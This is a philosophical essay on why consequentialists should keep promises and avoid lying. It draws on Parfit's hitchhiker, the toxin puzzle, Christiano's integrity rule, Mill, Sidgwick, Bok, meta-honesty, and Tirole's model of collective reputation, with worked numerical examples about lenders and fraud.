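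Gauthier also has to show that it is rational to act on the disposition, not just to acquire it. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, once it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is rational to act on it towards similar people. It is a separate question whether that still holds after the man has received the benefit, when he is safely home and only has to pay.

### An altruist among people with other aims

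Gauthier wrote about people pursuing their own interests, but the formula doesn't require the payoffs to be personal gains. An altruist can measure them by the amount of good produced.

The man in the desert might be an altruist who would give the reward money to a charity as soon as he got home, because it would do more good there than with the driver. If she can tell that he would do this, she will leave him where he is, just as she would leave an egoist. He then can't do whatever good he would have done that evening. Parfit's proof that people with a shared aim don't face a prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply here, because the driver wants to be paid, while the altruist wants to make the world better. An altruist faces the same problem with lenders, customers or employees.

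An altruist is in one way less tempted to cheat than an egoist, because he also cares about the driver and has to subtract her loss from the good that the donation would do. But a rich egoist may see little point in cheating her for a bit more money, whereas an altruist can nearly always think of someone who needs it more. If he believes that cheating would be worth 3 units instead of 1, with the other payoffs as before and r = 1/2, the threshold for p/q rises from 3 to 9, so being trustworthy looks less worthwhile to him. The people he deals with can make the same calculation. If they know how much good he thinks their money could do elsewhere, they have more reason to watch him closely or refuse to deal with him.

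Altruists can't always trust each other either. Parfit's proof concerns what would *in fact* be best, and people who share an aim often disagree about that. Take two donors who both want to do as much good as possible, one by preventing malaria and the other by preventing pandemics. Each thinks that a grant to his own cause does 5 units of good and that a grant to the other's does none. They agree that a joint project would do 3 units for each grant it receives. By each donor's own estimate, the totals are

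both fund the joint project: 3 + 3 = 6,
both fund their own causes: 5 + 0 = 5,
he funds his own cause and the other funds the project: 5 + 3 = 8,
he funds the project and the other funds his own cause: 3 + 0 = 3.

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people with the same ultimate aim. Each believes that he would do more good by breaking their agreement, whatever the other does. If both act on this belief, they will both break the agreement, and each will think the result worse than if they had both kept it.

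## Why keep a commitment once breaking it looks better?

The two donors could try to escape their dilemma with a promise. Suppose the malaria donor pays his grant into the joint project in January because the pandemic donor has promised to do the same in February. In February, the pandemic donor still thinks his grant would do 5 units of good in his own field and only 3 in the project. The malaria donor can't take his money back, so breaking the promise looks better by 2 units. But if the malaria donor foresees this, he won't pay in January.

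### The desert and the toxin

The man in Parfit's desert has the same problem, since he has no reason to pay the driver once he is home. In Parfit's version, he loses only a night if the driver leaves him there. Later writers put him in more danger. In the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he is running out of water and will soon die, and the driver is an expert at reading faces.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows a man a toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars in the morning if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight, he intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon. Once he has the money, he may change his mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

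Intending to drink is harder than it looks. By the afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking can't change that. He knows he will then have no reason to drink, so at midnight he can't really intend to. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for action limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

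The man in the desert cheats the driver if he doesn't pay, but the man with the toxin would wrong nobody by pouring it away, because the billionaire has said he may. The toxin case therefore raises only the question of whether a good reason to make a commitment is also a reason to keep it.

### Act by act, by plan or by policy

Someone who chooses act by act does whatever has the best results from then on. He wouldn't pay the driver after the ride or drink the toxin after earning the million, so he gets neither. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* says that a person dies in the desert if he counts only what his act can still cause. He can sometimes protect himself with a binding contract, but otherwise he predictably does badly by his own standard.

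His defence is that the driver and the billionaire reward people for being disposed to act irrationally. He would gladly have had that disposition, but this doesn't make it rational to act on it. Parfit argues that, in the same way, it can be right to make yourself disposed to do something wrong. Suppose a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. He ought to let the criminal make the film, but it will still be wrong to help with the crimes. So even if it is right to become someone who keeps promises, it doesn't follow that it is right to keep a particular promise.

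Edward McClennen's answer is resolute choice, which means choosing the plan that is best as a whole and carrying it out even when another act looks better along the way. A resolute person pays the driver and drinks the toxin. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) objects that under the standard theory, people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", never as a real constraint, and so end up with second-best outcomes.

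The main difficulty is to explain why a person should still follow a plan after it has produced its benefit. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, notes that people usually judge whether an act is rational by how the person acting ranks the options at the time, and he asks why the present ranking should always be the standard. That is a fair question, but a defender of resolute choice also has to show why an earlier ranking should be the standard instead.

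A resolute person must also know when to drop a plan. If the man learns that the toxin is lethal, he shouldn't drink it, because he didn't know that when he made his plan. When the man from the desert gets home, he learns only that he is home, which he had planned for, so he should keep to his plan. The difference between new information and what was expected is clear in these cases, but an executive in a crisis can easily tell herself that she never foresaw anything like it.

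Updateless decision theory doesn't require an earlier plan. It tells people to act on the policy they would have chosen before they knew which situation they were in. Arbital suggests valuing the man's life at $1,000,000 and the payment at $1,000. Suppose the driver reads people correctly 90% of the time and rescues only those she expects to pay. The two policies are then worth

pay once home: 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100,
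don't pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

Paying is the better policy even if she is right only 51% of the time. So he pays, although he is already safe.

But the policy of paying was best on average over several possible situations, including one where he dies in the desert, and he now knows he isn't in that one. If only actual results matter, it is hard to see why he should spend $1,000 because of something that didn't happen. He also has to decide how much of his knowledge to set aside when he judges the policies, and the best policy may depend on that choice.

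### Acting as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano's *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016) turns this kind of reasoning into a rule for ordinary life. Christiano picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but he judges each option as if choosing it would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Take the pandemic donor's promise. Breaking it in February would gain 2 units. But if the malaria donor had known that he would break it, there would have been no January grant, and the project would have lost the 3 units that grant produced. Under Christiano's rule, the pandemic donor counts that loss:

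2 − 3 = −1,

so he keeps the promise.

The same reasoning applies to secrets. Suppose a colleague tells the manager in confidence that he is ill. Telling the board would help it plan, which is worth 4 units. But if he had known she would tell, he would have hidden his illness, and his mistakes at work would have done the company 10 units of harm. So she should keep the secret. The harm counts even though he has already confided in her, because on Christiano's view one should decide as if one didn't yet know whether the other person would share the secret.

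*The Quaker and the Parselmouth*, a blog post about keeping one's word, quotes Yudkowsky's example of a serial killer who confesses to a priest and plans to kill again. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should stay silent, because the killer would never have come without the seal of the confessional, and the priest now has a chance to talk him out of killing again. This reasoning fails for a killer who boasts to anyone who will listen, since he would have confessed without the promise of secrecy.

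Christiano wants people to be predictably glad that they dealt with him. He thinks the principle "my word is inviolable" is too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks it is insufficient, because someone bound only by the literal content of his word isn't much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. He allows exceptions even to honesty, but expects that they won't surprise anyone who knows his rule.

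He doesn't believe that his choices change the past. People form their opinion of him from their experience of him and of similar people, from his reputation, and from their attempts to read his character and predict his reasoning. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity, and that together they account for all of what people expect of him. Pretending that his choice controls their expectations should therefore lead to roughly the same decisions.

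This argument overlooks that a lender's trust in the manager may rest mostly on ten years of honest accounts, which nothing she does today can change. Christiano can reply that the same character produced both the old accounts and today's choice, so the two are correlated. But that correlation gives someone a reason to be honest today only if they already choose policies rather than individual acts, and Christiano admits that some of his reasons depend on updateless decision theory.

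He also limits the pretence. If two people are trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that picking 17 makes the other person expect 17.

The word "everyone" causes more trouble. *Taking integrity literally*, a post on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, considers someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If the neighbours and the police knew he was the kind of person who would do this, they would search his house. Christiano replied that he need only imagine them knowing he would act subversively *if* he were a dissident. The post answers that it was unsafe to let people believe even this under the Nazis. The rule needs some limit on whose trust is worth protecting, and a person who wants to deceive someone will be tempted to exclude them.

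### Does a small chance of discovery make a breach safe?

Christiano also argues that a low chance of getting caught helps a wrongdoer much less than it seems to. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting that Bob has treated her badly. If she would think ten times worse of him for the breach that was harder to detect, the expected damage is the same. With 10 units of damage for the easily detected breach, it is

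0.5 × 10 = 5,
0.05 × 100 = 5.

He gives three reasons to expect this. To deter a breach that she will rarely detect, Alice has to penalise it ten times as heavily. She also sees only a tenth as many such breaches, so she learns more from each one. And people are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they probably won't get caught.

Her evidence supports the tenfold figure best in a long relationship. Catching Bob once in 100 chances to cheat her suggests that he cheated about twice if she detects half of his breaches, and about 20 times if she detects one in twenty.

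The argument fails if Bob has had only one chance to cheat. Suppose cheats would take that chance 80% of the time and mostly honest people 10%. At a 50% detection rate, Alice catches 40% of the cheats and 5% of the others. At a 5% rate, she catches 4% and 0.5%. In both cases, catching Bob multiplies the odds that he is a cheat by eight. The lower detection rate therefore does make the breach ten times safer for him, unless Alice also takes its secrecy as a sign of bad character.

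The argument from deterrence has limits too. Christiano concedes that very large penalties may be disproportionately burdensome to impose. Alice can't withdraw more than all her trust. If she would withdraw 30% of it over the easily detected breach, Bob's expected loss is 15%. For the other breach, his expected loss can't be more than 5%, even if she would withdraw all of it. She also has a commitment problem of her own, because punishing Bob won't undo what he did. A commenter on the post objected that people usually can't tell how likely an offender thought he was to get caught.

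When discovery is unlikely, the expected damage from breaking a commitment is probably smaller, though by less than you would expect from the odds alone. The risk of discovery gives the least protection against someone who plans to deceive people once, in a situation he thinks won't recur.

About six years later, Christiano commented that he still broadly endorsed the post, but had come to think that his attempts to justify such norms by consequences alone involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". He had also grown more sympathetic to other moral intuitions. Even so, he found some of the consequentialist arguments for ordinary morality more convincing than before, and he still called integrity an unusually robust ethical conclusion.

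Most of the motivated reasoning described so far has favoured breaking rules, but Christiano's favoured keeping one. He wrote in the original post that he found the ideal of integrity viscerally compelling. Someone who feels that way may accept a weak argument that integrity is always beneficial, and then have no answer when a clever person shows him a case where it isn't.

### Would people trust integrity that is only a strategy?

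*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) asks readers to choose between two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for his organs, because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but his reason is that discovery would harm him and the reputation of consequentialism. The post predicts that most people would choose Andrew. Bob could end up killing a patient if he underestimated the risk of discovery even once, or if he correctly judged that there was none.

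People could have the same suspicion about someone who follows Christiano's rule only because it brings good results. The post therefore proposes that consequentialists acquire real side constraints, which are limits on what they will do even to get better results. They could also come to value integrity for its own sake. How far they should go depends on how much trust they would gain and how often the constraint would stop them from doing what is best.

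Bob gains the extra trust only if his change is nearly irrevocable. If an argument could persuade him to drop his constraint, patients would have to worry that he might hear one. But as with Railton's demon, people who permanently gave up consequentialism would have no reason to return to it when the world changed. Parfit therefore suggests that a few people should keep believing it, in case everyone else's beliefs came to make something like nuclear war more likely.

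Commenters on the proposal asked how anyone could make such a change and how they would prove it to others. Like the man with the toxin, Bob can't produce the attitude just because having it would benefit him. The post more modestly suggests that people can stop overriding the moral intuitions they already have, and adds that most self-described consequentialists probably have some of these constraints already. A manager who has always hated lying only needs to stop treating that aversion as a bias to overcome. She doesn't have to prove she has it, since the people who know her have seen it.

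### Ordinary promises

Critics of consequentialism often say that it can't explain why people should keep everyday promises. W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would do 1,000 units of good if kept and 1,001 if broken, and thought most people would say to keep it. Liberman finds such numbers too abstract to test anyone's intuitions, so she gives a more concrete case. Alyssa is stuck on a delayed plane, and a stranger, Brendan, gets her to promise to write a one-star review of the airline. He will never know whether she does, one more review will make no difference, and writing it will annoy her slightly. Liberman thinks Alyssa still has at least a weak obligation to write the review, and that act consequentialists can't explain why.

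They can accept this and say that she has no such obligation, or they can explain the intuition away. In an example from Alastair Norcross, John promises his dying grandfather to return a nearly worthless statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it. Norcross answers, much as Railton did about Juan, that selling the statue may be right and that people who object may be judging John's character rather than his act. Liberman doubts that this explanation works for every case, and it seems not to work for Alyssa, who already breaks casual promises all the time.

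Hooker can say that Alyssa should write the review. He thinks the best rule about promises has no exception for those that benefit nobody, because people would too easily decide that their own promises benefit nobody. Liberman replies that this argument may also rule out excuses that are sometimes good. People could just as easily persuade themselves that someone had misled them into promising, or that a more important duty had come up. She suggests that Hooker could allow more excuses if other people judged the excuses and blamed anyone who abused them. She concludes that promises count against consequentialism, but not enough to refute it.

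Cholbi (2013) argues in *A plethora of promises* that if promises matter because they assure people that something good will happen, then utilitarianism implies that people often have a duty to make them, not only to keep them. Suppose Matilda and Ned would both be happier married, but each is wary of commitment. Since the vows would make them feel secure, Matilda apparently has a duty to propose. Yet most people think that making a promise is optional. Utilitarians must therefore either accept a great many duties to promise or give up their best explanation of why people should keep promises.

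Liberman thinks the duty is narrower than this, because Ned may prefer no proposal to one that Matilda makes out of duty. But Liberman accepts that the duty will sometimes arise. In another of Cholbi's cases, Cecilia is by far the best candidate for mayor and ought to run. If she promises to run, her supporters will worry less and she will be less likely to back out, so she ought to promise as well. Utilitarians can probably accept that, since they already think she should run. But a promise also gives other people a say over what she does next. If a better candidate appears, she can't simply recalculate and withdraw, because she must first ask her supporters to release her.

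## Is there a consequentialist case for almost never lying?

Cecilia's supporters have to trust her about what she will do, but people more often have to trust each other about past or present facts. A lender must decide whether to believe the manager's accounts even if she has never promised the lender anything.

### Four ways to keep a lender in the dark

Suppose a lender asks the manager whether any of her company's loans are in trouble, and one is. If she says "none", she lies, because she says something she believes is false and wants him to believe it. If she truthfully says that the company has had its best quarter, hoping he will infer that the loans are fine, she misleads him. If she says that she doesn't discuss individual loans, she withholds the information. If she had promised to report bad loans within a week and doesn't, she breaks a promise, but she lied only if she never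 meant to keep it.

The lender may lose the same money in all four cases, so a consequentialist might doubt that the differences matter. Sidgwick reports in *The Methods of Ethics* that many people thought it was acceptable to protect a secret by dodging a question or misleading the questioner, as long as they said nothing false. He says others thought it was mere formalism to object to one way of deceiving people more than another.

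But a lender who knows that the manager never says anything false can ask her whether every loan is up to date, and she then has to tell him or visibly refuse. If she is also willing to lie, no question will help him. A rule against lying is also easier to check than a rule against misleading people, though the line between lying and not lying is less clear than it looks. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to an essay of Yudkowsky's, points out that words have many uses and that even "literally false" is ambiguous. And someone who avoids only false sentences can still ruin a lender who doesn't know what to ask, so the manager needs a rule against misleading her lenders as well as one against lying to them.

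### Mill's argument and Sidgwick's doubts

Mill admitted that a lie would often get someone out of a momentary difficulty, but he thought telling it was nearly always a mistake. He argued that a strong feeling for the truth is one of the most useful things people can cultivate in themselves, and that every departure from the truth makes what people say a little less trustworthy. In his view, the lack of such trust holds back civilisation more than anything else. He wrote that someone who lies for convenience acts the part of one of mankind's "worst enemies".

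Even so, Mill allowed exceptions, such as hiding information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. The lie has to save somebody, preferably a person other than the liar, from a great and undeserved evil, and denying the fact must be the only way to hide it. He wanted people to acknowledge these exceptions and define their limits, so that they wouldn't spread.

Mill probably exaggerates how much one lie weakens trust in general. Sidgwick observes that an army marching over a bridge might break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to break it. A lie can still greatly affect the liar's own habits and how much the people around her believe her, and Mill's argument is most convincing about those effects.

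Sidgwick was willing to consider more exceptions. If people may kill to defend themselves, he wrote, it seems strange that they may not lie when a lie would defend them better. His neatest example is a voter who lies when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. Lies usually do harm by misleading the listener and by weakening trust. In this case, misleading the questioner is good. Everyone could also openly follow a rule that permits this lie, because if people stopped believing what anyone says about their vote, that would only help keep the ballot secret.

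Some moralists had argued that openly permitting a lie defeats itself, since nobody will then believe it. Sidgwick replies that this loss of belief is sometimes what we want. He adds that people's beliefs aren't purely rational. For example, jurors know that an advocate has to argue whatever his client tells him to, but a skilful advocate still persuades them.

### What rare lies do to a person's word

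Mill's worry about trust can be made more exact. An engineer inspects projects and reports whether they are safe. Before she reports, her listener thinks that a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She always says "safe" when it is, and when it isn't, she says "safe" anyway with probability l. When he hears "safe", he should believe it with probability

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × l) = 1 ÷ (1 + l).

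If l is 0.02, he should be 98% confident that the project is safe, and if l is 0.5, only 67%. If l is 1, he should stay at 50%, because he learns nothing from her report. Lies do more damage when he starts out worried. If he had put the chance that the project was safe at only 10%, hearing her say "safe" should raise it to 85% if l is 0.02, but only to 18% if l is 0.5.

Now suppose she lies only when a lot is at stake. She inspects 1,000 projects, half of them unsafe. She always tells the truth about 980 of them. The other 20 are so important that cancelling one could ruin the company, and she lies about 5 of the 10 unsafe ones. That is only 5 lies in 1,000 reports, so her overall record would justify 99% confidence when she says "safe". But on the 20 important projects l is 0.5, so "safe" deserves only 67% confidence.

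If the listener knows this and won't go ahead with less than 90% confidence, he will turn down all 20 projects, including the 10 that are safe. Then neither her lies nor her true reports achieve anything. To give him 90% confidence, she could lie about at most one in nine of the unsafe projects. Her problem is narrower than the one Hodgson feared, which was that perfect utilitarians couldn't believe each other about anything. People can believe this engineer about most things, but not about the things for which they most need her word.

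She could reply that the listener doesn't know her policy. If he goes by her overall record, he will believe her, and all five lies will work. But people investigate failures on important projects more thoroughly than other failures, so these are the lies they are most likely to find. They can also infer her policy from her opinions. A borrower who tells everyone that only results matter gives his lenders reason to think he will lie when the results are important enough. When Alameda's lenders grew anxious in June 2022, they needed a borrower whose accounts would still be true in a bad month.

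### Lies that depend on secrecy

Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might sometimes be justified in acting on a rule that would be disastrous if everyone followed it, as long as he had good reason to think few people would. He compared this to celibacy, which nobody objects to in a few people because most people will go on wanting children. But he thought lying was different, because people would become less reluctant to lie if they all came to believe they could lie whenever they liked, whereas the wish for children doesn't depend on thinking celibacy wrong.

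Someone who makes this kind of exception therefore has to hide it. Sidgwick accepted that, on utilitarian principles, it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He even thought utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly secret. But he added that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that a secret lie would do no harm on the whole.

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed nearly the opposite in *Lying* (1978). She asks anyone thinking of lying to look first for a truthful alternative, and then to ask whether he could defend the lie before a public of reasonable people, which must include people in the position of those he would deceive. Consulting his own conscience and a few like-minded colleagues isn't enough, because liars tend to overrate the good their lies do and overlook the damage to trust. He must be able to defend lies of that kind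 publicly, though he doesn't have to announce the particular lie.

Sidgwick's view may be correct as a criterion of rightness, but Bok's test is a better decision procedure. Swindlers think "this will do good only if nobody knows that people do it" all the time and honest altruists only rarely, and anyone who thinks it is badly placed to tell which he is. The false balance sheet fails Bok's test because, if lenders knew that hedge funds falsify their accounts whenever lenders are nervous, a balance sheet would be worthless just when they asked for one.

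### Murderers, enemies and card players

Kant notoriously thought it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether his victim is hiding in your house. Most consequentialists think lying to him is obviously right, and this exception can be public. If everyone knows that decent people lie to murderers, the murderer learns nothing from being told "he isn't here", and honest people lose nothing they want to keep. Sidgwick says that we shouldn't refrain from deceiving rogues merely for fear that they will be less able to trust honest people.

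The exception stays narrow as long as the danger is immediate and the questioner's purpose is plain. A lender who is about to withdraw his money from a company is asking about money he has a right to, even if the manager feels that he is attacking her company.

Enemies are harder to define. Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in principle with meeting deceit with deceit. In *Public Morality* (1898), he similarly allowed that a state's earlier misconduct might justify other states in departing from ideal conduct, for example by using deception in diplomacy. *The Quaker and the Parselmouth* gives a reason to be more careful. It describes an imaginary world of Quakers, who almost never lie, and Actors, whose word nobody relies on. A Quaker who breaks his word to an Actor destroys the trust that had made Actors willing to lend to him, while an Actor who breaks his word to a Quaker has no such trust to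 destroy. On this view, someone's lying is a reason to trust him less, but not to be less honest with him.

Each argument seems right about a different kind of statement. In a war, each side expects the other to use camouflage and false signals, so using them doesn't make anyone's promises less credible. But each side also needs the other to believe it when it offers a truce or promises to spare prisoners. If an army lies about those things, its enemies won't surrender. So even someone with real enemies has reason to keep some of his statements completely reliable. And a founder who starts to count journalists or regulators as enemies is probably looking for an excuse to lie to them.

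Poker players agree to let one another bluff, so a bluff doesn't weaken trust outside the game. Buyers and sellers have a similar understanding when they haggle, though it covers claims like "I can't go any higher" and not lies about whether the car's brakes work. The exception applies only if the other side has accepted the rules. Sidgwick's advocate is a doubtful case for this reason. The law allows him to say what he doesn't believe, within strict limits, but the jurors he persuades never accepted these rules, and Sidgwick leaves open how far this is justifiable. An executive who says that everyone in her industry exaggerates can test the excuse by asking whether her lenders would also say that everyone does.

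### Secrets that a refusal gives away

Christiano's rule is to act as if everyone would know he was the kind of person who acts that way. He makes an exception in *Integrity for consequentialists*, where he says he will probably lie if someone asks him a question he doesn't want to answer and refusing would reveal the answer.

People can often avoid such lies by refusing more often. Suppose that at any time 5% of the manager's staff are seriously ill, and that a board member asks her about one of them. If she refuses to answer only when the person is ill, her refusal reveals the illness. If she never discusses anyone's health, it reveals nothing, and he still thinks the chance is 5%. She doesn't even have to be fully consistent. If she always refuses when the person is ill and refuses half the time when the person is well, the chance of illness given a refusal is

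0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Meta-Honesty*, thinks a policy of refusing to answer, whether or not there is something to hide, works for special subjects, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but not in general. Someone who hid a fugitive last night would also have to refuse to say what he did on nights when he had nothing to hide, and the police wouldn't accept his long-standing policy as an excuse.

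That leaves a few cases where only a lie will keep the secret. Whether the lie is defensible depends mostly on whether the questioner has a claim to the answer. Nobody has a claim to know how a voter voted, but a depositor does have a claim to know whether an exchange still has his money, even though refusing to tell him would also give the secret away. Christiano's rule excludes the exchange's lie, though his exception might seem to cover it if read alone. The depositor would never have handed over his money if he had known that the exchange would lie to him about this.

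### Kind lies

Most exceptions in ordinary life are smaller, such as praising a friend's dull speech or thanking an aunt for an ugly jumper. Mill's argument implies that even these lies weaken trust, and *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) tested whether they do.

In their first experiment, 121 people received a message from a partner about how a coin had landed, and then had to say how it had landed. If they got it right, the partner earned $2 and they earned nothing. If they got it wrong, the partner earned $1.75 and they earned $1. A partner who lied about the coin therefore gave up 25 cents so that the other person could have a dollar. The participants then learned the payoffs and whether their partner had lied. Next, they could keep a dollar or pass it to the same partner, who would receive $3 and could return half or keep everything. Of the people whose partner had lied,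 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth.

The pattern held even when participants had only watched their partner deal with someone else, so they weren't just returning a favour. It also held when the lie cost the liar nothing or earned him money. But the truth-tellers in these experiments were selfish, so participants may have been reacting to the selfishness. A further experiment reversed the payments for some partners, which made honesty the generous choice. Participants then trusted generous partners about equally whether or not they had lied.

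The last experiment, with 457 people, measured two kinds of trust separately. Participants learned that a partner had either told lies that helped the other player in four rounds of the coin game or told the truth in all four, even though this left the other player worse off. Some participants then decided whether to pass the partner money. Others heard the partner claim that the amount of money in a jar was odd or even, and decided whether to rely on the claim or check it. Relying on it paid $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, while checking paid $1 for certain. Someone who cared only about the money should have relied on the claim only if they thought it more than two-thirds likely to be true.

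| Experiment | After a kind lie | After the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money, having played the coin game with the partner | 56% | 32% |
| Passed money, having only watched | 39% | 21% |
| Passed money, when the lie cost the liar nothing or paid him | 63% | 37% |
| Passed money, when lie and truth were equally generous | 48% | 47% |
| Passed money, after four rounds | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the partner's word, after four rounds | 37% | 57% |

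So people seemed more willing to trust the kind liars with money, but less willing to believe them. In a pilot study, 31% of people relied on the word of a partner they knew nothing about. Telling four kind lies therefore left someone about as likely to be believed as a stranger, while telling four awkward truths made them considerably more likely to be believed.

The participants were strangers dealing with small sums, and they knew for certain that the lies were meant to help. Outside a laboratory, people usually have only the liar's word for that. For example, lenders have no table of payoffs to check when a manager says she hid a loss for their own good.

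Levine later said in an interview that any lie, kind or selfish, makes people less likely to believe what the liar says. Her later paper, *Community standards of deception*, finds that people consider a lie ethical, and want to be lied to, when they think the lie prevents unnecessary harm. Chicago Booth Review gives the example of someone who asks a friend whether she looks all right. She would want the truth at home, where she could still change clothes, but not at the bar, where it would only spoil her evening.

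Speakers sometimes misjudge what listeners want. Levine's research includes cases where speakers think it is fine to lie and listeners disagree. In seven experiments with 3,883 people, described in an abstract Yudkowsky quotes, speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the reverse. Speakers focused more on their own guilt, and listeners on whether they had been helped or harmed.

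The exception for kind lies is therefore probably sound when the listener can't use the truth and would agree that it wasn't worth hearing. Mill's example of the dangerously ill patient mostly fails this test. The patient may be too weak to hear the news today, but if he is dying, he may need it to make a will, refuse a painful treatment or say goodbye.

### Being honest about when one would lie

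Yudkowsky has tried for most of his life never to say anything literally false, but he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic. He therefore wanted a rule he could keep without exception. His rule, which he calls meta-honesty, is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and never to lie about the circumstances in which one would lie.

He explains how this helps a listener. Suppose a friend asks what he did last night, and he says he stayed at home. If she knows his exceptions, she can rule out that he went to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. She can also rule out a secret date, because he would have said he couldn't tell her. She can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive, because his exceptions allow him to lie about that. But since she knows this, she can still believe him about the rest.

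People could also use questions about honesty to extract secrets. If the Gestapo officer asks a man whether he would lie about hiding Jews, an honest "yes" might get his house searched. Under the rule, people may therefore refuse such questions or answer a more abstract one, but they may never answer falsely. Innocent people should do the same, so that a refusal won't look like guilt.

Yudkowsky insists that meta-honesty doesn't make a lie acceptable just because one would admit to it. He asks people to notice each false thing they say and consider whether they would publicly defend it as a case where even an unusually honest person should lie. This is close to Bok's test, except that somebody may actually ask. Pace (2019) gives such an answer in his review of *Meta-Honesty*, saying that he might tell outright falsehoods to free a friend unjustly imprisoned by a corrupt government.

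Yudkowsky doubts that the idea will work for everyone. People may hear only that lying is sometimes all right, and he suspects that rules lose much of their force once people stop calling them absolute. He also doesn't fully solve the problem that someone willing to lie for a large enough cause may have reason to lie about when he would lie. A founder who needs a loan to save the world, for example, has as much reason to lie about his honesty as about his accounts. Yudkowsky answers that people must treat lies about when they would lie as absolutely forbidden, but that works only for someone who can keep at least one rule whatever is at stake.

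Still, asking people to state their exceptions separates the acceptable ones from the rest quite well. A person can tell everyone she knows that she would lie to a murderer, bluff at cards, conceal her vote and tell a friend at a party that he looks fine. They will trust her almost as much as before, though they will give her compliments less weight. In a war, they will expect her to deceive the enemy about where the troops are but not about a truce. She can also say that she might lie to protect a friend's secret from someone with no right to it, if she has first tried refusing to answer. But she can't tell her lenders that she will send them false accounts whenever she thinks enough lives depend on it, because they would then have no reason to believe any accounts she sent while she thought so.

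## Who pays when one member of a moral movement breaks the rules?

If lenders catch a manager falsifying her accounts, they may start to doubt other people who resemble her, such as honest managers in the same industry or people who share her moral views. Someone who breaks a rule for a cause therefore risks other people's reputations as well as her own.

### How a group gets a reputation

The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), a working paper he revised and published in 1996. In his model, an employer can offer a worker either a valuable task, which goes badly if the worker is corrupt, or a safer, less valuable one. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. The employer may not hear about a worker's past cheating, so he also considers how others in the worker's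 group have behaved.

The group's reputation matters only because the employer knows something about each worker, but not everything. He could ignore the group if he knew every worker's full record, and workers would have no incentive to protect the group's good name if he knew nothing about them individually.

Suppose a donor thinks that 5% of a movement's fundraisers are dishonest, and that dishonest fundraisers get caught 40% of the time. If he meets one with a clean record, the chance that she is dishonest is

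0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3%.

After a scandal, he thinks that 30% of them are dishonest. The same fundraiser, with the same clean record, now looks much worse:

0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

In Tirole's model, corruption can stay high permanently after even a temporary rise. People who cheated during the rise have spoiled their records, so they have less to lose by cheating again. While they are around, employers suspect everyone, so newcomers gain too little from honesty and cheat too. A brief crackdown doesn't restore trust, because employers need to see a long enough run of honest behaviour to change their minds. Tirole says this is only an example, and that he hasn't shown corruption generally rises faster than it falls.

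Tirole explains stereotypes by a group's history, without assuming that its members share any trait. But the members of a moral movement do share moral beliefs. If one of them commits fraud because he thinks only results matter, outsiders learn something about other people who think so. They would learn much less about them if he had only wanted to get rich.

### Whose losses go into the sum?

Suppose someone in a movement of 100 organisations could break a rule and gain 10 units of good for the cause. There is a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the movement 500 units in lost donations, recruits and influence, or 5 units for each organisation. If she counts only her own organisation's loss, the breach is worth

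10 − 0.05 × 5 = +9.75.

If she counts everyone's, it is worth

10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.

An egoist might have no reason to care about the other 99 organisations, but an impartial consequentialist has to count their losses in full. The breach is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. Altruists may misjudge this by favouring their own part of the movement or underestimating the damage.

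It is easy to favour one's own part of a movement while feeling impartial. Effective altruists work on global poverty, animal welfare and the risk of human extinction, among other things, and many of them think that one of these matters far more than the rest. Suppose she thinks the other organisations' work is worth only a tenth of what they think it is worth. The breach then comes to

10 − 0.05 × (5 + 0.1 × 495) ≈ +7.3.

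Breaking the rule looks worthwhile to her if she values the other organisations' work at less than about 39% of what they think it is worth. She may be right about which causes matter most, but the other organisations would bear 99% of the damage, and she hasn't asked for their consent.

She may also underestimate the damage because it is hard to see. She knows what she would do with the 10 units, but nobody can name the people who would have joined the movement and didn't.

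Altruists can also fall into a version of Tirole's trap. Suppose a past scandal has left the movement with so little reputation that another exposure would do only 150 units of damage. The same breach now has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 150 = +2.5. Each new breach also makes it harder for the movement to recover. She should count that harm too, but it is even harder to estimate than the immediate loss.

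These sums also leave out the people the breach harms directly, such as FTX's customers, who would have suffered just as much if its founder had never mentioned effective altruism.

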